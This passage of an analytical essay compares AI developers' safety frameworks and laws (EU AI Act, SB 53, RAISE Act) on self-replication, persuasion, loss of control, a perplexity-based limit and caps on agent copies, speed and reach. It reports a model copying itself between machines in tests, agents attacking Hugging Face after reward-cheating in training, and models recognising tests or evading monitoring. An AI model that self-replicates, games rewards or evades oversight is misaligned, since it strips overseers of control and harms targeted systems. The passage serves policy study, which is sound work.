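OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked "model autonomy", and its highest level included a model that could survive and copy itself in the outside world. In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication to a list of research categories, which cover abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to meet those criteria. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version left out this threshold.

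The developers' main reason is sound but incomplete. Copying does no harm by itself, and a weak model that copies itself may be no worse than an ordinary botnet. But Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company cannot rely on defending only against threats it can describe in detail. That objection has since become stronger. When Anthropic demoted its threshold, the models that could copy themselves were poor at hacking, but by 2026 some were good at both. A hacking threshold would catch the most skilled of these but might miss a moderately skilled model that becomes hard to remove because it spreads.

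### Who still has thresholds for persuasion and loss of control?

OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped persuasion entirely, even as a research category. The company said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion, though others praised the framework for its greater attention to replication. Mowshowitz did not accept either decision.

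Persuasion fits OpenAI's criteria poorly because its effects usually build up slowly and then fade, but an election result is much harder to reverse. Restrictions on campaigning cover what customers do with ChatGPT, but ChatGPT itself has the greatest reach. For ChatGPT's own behavior, people have to rely on OpenAI's rules for its models.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Because this threshold depends partly on the size of the expected harm, the number of people a model reaches can matter. A persuasive model could meet it in an assistant with a billion users but not in one with a thousand.

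For loss of control, DeepMind looks at whether a model understands its own situation and can act covertly enough to undermine human control. A higher level covers models that could do this even while people monitor their reasoning. Both levels are based on a model's abilities, regardless of its job.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems differs because it depends partly on how people use the system. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have only a "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals independently and covertly. Such a system must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model can therefore cross this threshold without becoming more capable if a company gives it more access. Of the developers' thresholds, this one comes closest to the idea that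 a system with limited abilities can be dangerous because of its access and how much people rely on it.

For this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage, but it promises only to describe its own models' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk in regular reports. It expects to meet the stricter standard but does not guarantee it. The 2026 rewrite introduced this split between promises and recommendations. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

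### What do the laws count?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to setting a threshold for reach. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Its criteria include the model's number of weights, test results, autonomy and "scalability", the tools it can use, and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can also consider the number of individual users, but neither number automatically leads to designation.

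Developers of such models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act gave the Commission power to fine developers from August 2026.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code lists self-replication among the possible causes of loss of control, and its definition of manipulation includes the targeting of large populations. Developers must also consider whether harm could spread faster than people can respond, whether the model can run in parallel, and how many people use it. But they define their own risk levels, mainly by ability, and the code sets no threshold for the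 number of copies or users.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The possible causes include a model that evades its developer's control and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Neither requires general human-level ability. But the words "single incident" could exclude some harm done by many copies of a model. If 1,000 separate break-ins each caused $2 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but each break-in would be far below the $1 billion threshold.

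The number of training operations has become a poor guide to ability. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, and said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

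Even a lower threshold would not count the computing power a model uses after training. A million copies of the model from the earlier copy-year calculation would use about 6.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, more than six times the EU's training threshold. If training had taken only 9 × 10^24 operations, the model would stay below that threshold however many copies were running.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. In *AI #148*, Mowshowitz calls it New York's version of California's SB 53, helpful but weaker than hoped. As signed, it was due to take effect in January 2027 and to require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The attack on Hugging Face spread within hours, so reports filed under either deadline would help people learn from an incident more than stop it.

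All the schemes below also consider a model's skill, its training computation or both:

| Scheme | Speed | Number of copies | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Only the pace of AI research | Only through the cost of replacing researchers | Reliance and access, but not number of users |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Only the pace of AI research | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Only the pace of AI research | No | Partly, through the scale of harm |
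| EU AI Act | Not directly | Possibly, through "scalability" | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Developers must consider it | Developers must consider it | Developers must consider it |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |

### Do red lines on self-replication still make sense?

A red line is a proposed limit that nobody should cross, whatever safeguards they have. The Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up at a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, call for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". They are often cited as the first red line on replication, but they do not prohibit it. The word "quantity" makes the principles one of the few texts to treat a growing number of copies as a danger in itself.

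In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including Bengio and Russell, said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Two months later, in a statement from a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU named replication without human approval as a possible source of severe risk. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and gave self-replication as one example.

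At least one model has already crossed the Beijing line, if the line is taken literally. In Palisade's tests of May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from machine to machine without human help. The researchers had approved this by telling it to, but its ability to copy itself does not depend on anyone's approval. Nobody can recall the model, because it is open-weight.

Governments can still prohibit conduct. They could make it a crime to release an agent that copies itself onto other people's computers, for example, although laws against hacking already cover most such cases. They could also require developers to withhold the weights of future models that can break into well-defended networks and copy themselves there. This rule would be narrower than the line drawn in Beijing, but a government could enforce it against the companies that train such models.

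### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold, based on how well a model predicts text. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The requirements for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

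The main yardstick would be perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A model in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, learns to predict the next token in a text. Testers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each correct token:

log-perplexity = −(sum of ln(probability of each correct token)) ÷ number of tokens

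A lower number means better predictions. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69. The probabilities below follow from OpenAI's figures, assuming that it uses natural logarithms:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
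| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| A coming stage | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Not yet known |

Pachocki argues that benchmarks soon become too easy, while this measure has remained useful since GPT-2. It also works the same way whether people or AI systems do the research. This matters because Pachocki thinks AI could produce a burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than methods for monitoring models can improve.

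Nobody could predict from perplexity alone which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki acknowledges this, and that developers' scores are hard to compare because they use different data. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. As models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in ability, so a limit set slightly too low could permit far more than intended. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the company calculated them from its internal code.

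Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that perplexity misses too much to serve as a limit by itself. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. This can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity score.

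Among OpenAI's older models, for example, GPT-4o and o1 both scored about 0.904, but they rate 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 0.876, and let through o3, which scored 0.902, although o3 is more capable on that index, at 149 compared with 137.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by altering the training so that a model scored worse but was just as strong. If a limit applied only to pretraining, developers would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which may cause more misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. That fits OpenAI's finding that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had earned rewards after cheating in training.

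There is some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. On Anthropic's automatic measure of misalignment, where lower is better, its smallest recent model scored 3.19 and its largest 2.67. But Kaplan warned that models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes such scores harder to interpret.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, which perplexity would not have measured. But pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so perplexity would have reflected much of the progress in 2026.

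OpenAI has not proposed where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a proposal for US law on the same day as Altman and Brockman. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), public agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block dangerous ones, and developers would assess risks before each new round of training. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. This is one of the few proposals to limit speed directly, though it limits the speed of development, not how fast a model acts.

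### Could one measure register speed, copies and reach?

Perplexity is a property of a model's weights, so the score is the same whether one copy is running or ten million, and whether the model has no users or a billion. It also stays the same when the model gets cheaper to run. If running costs fall 13-fold in a year, a criminal with a fixed budget can run 13 times as many copies of a model that was within the limit the year before.

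An index of general ability, such as Anthropic's, has the same limitation. It captures the gains from reinforcement learning but is still based on a model's test scores.

A measure of what a whole group of agents achieves would work better. Kaplan suggests tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, and one of Anthropic's thresholds already depends on this. It applies when the pace of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have otherwise. If the usual yearly gain were 9-fold, this would mean an 81-fold gain. Faster agents, extra copies and greater skill would all raise the result, and nobody would need to separate their contributions. For cyberattacks, governments could track how soon criminals exploit a flaw after a company publishes a fix. But such measures can show a danger only after it has begun to have effects,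 unless they rely on forecasts of those effects.

Developers can still use a measure of ability to decide when to carry out broader tests. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and Kaplan would add tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of AI development done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as models' scores.

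### Limiting speed, copies and reach directly

Developers and governments could also limit the multipliers, for example by capping the number of concurrent instances that may work together. In the earlier example of a break-in that requires four discoveries, 700 agents that share what they find almost always succeed, while a group of 50 succeeds about 2% of the time. But if a company runs 14 separate groups of 50, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 29%, so a cap helps less when someone can start another group. It is also hard to define an instance, since one fast agent can do the work of several slow ones. A cap would also hinder useful projects such as OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which took about 10,000 agents.

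Limits on action rates would give people more time to respond. They suit actions that are easy to count, such as payments, messages or login attempts. A limit has to cover the whole group of agents, because 1,000 agents that each take six actions a minute together take 100 a second. Slower agents are less useful to honest customers, and defenders may need to act quickly. A rate limit also does little if nobody is monitoring the agents. OpenAI overlooked the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, so slower agents would not have helped much.

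Restricting network access can prevent harm rather than slow it down, because an agent that cannot reach the internet cannot attack a company or deceive a stranger there. According to UA.News, Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, mainly to make the weights harder to steal. But many agents are useful because they can browse the web and send messages, so few customers would accept complete isolation. Isolation can also fail, as it did in OpenAI's July test. Companies could limit each agent to the sites its task requires, but agents can misuse permitted sites too, as the ones that cluttered public wikis did.

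Staged release limits reach by giving a new model to a small share of users first. If a harm affects one user in 100,000, a first stage of about 300,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case. That would be 0.025% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so even a rare harm could appear before most people had the model. Someone would still have to recognise it, and slow effects, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, might take months to show. A small trial would also miss harms that arise only when millions of people get the same advice at once. Developers have a commercial reason to rush the stages, which is an argument for setting minimum stage sizes and waiting times in law.

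All four limits are easiest to apply to models that a company runs on its own computers. Once a model's weights are published, the developer cannot limit the number of copies or users. Cloud companies could cap how many chips an unverified customer may rent, but this would not affect someone who runs a small model on hijacked machines.
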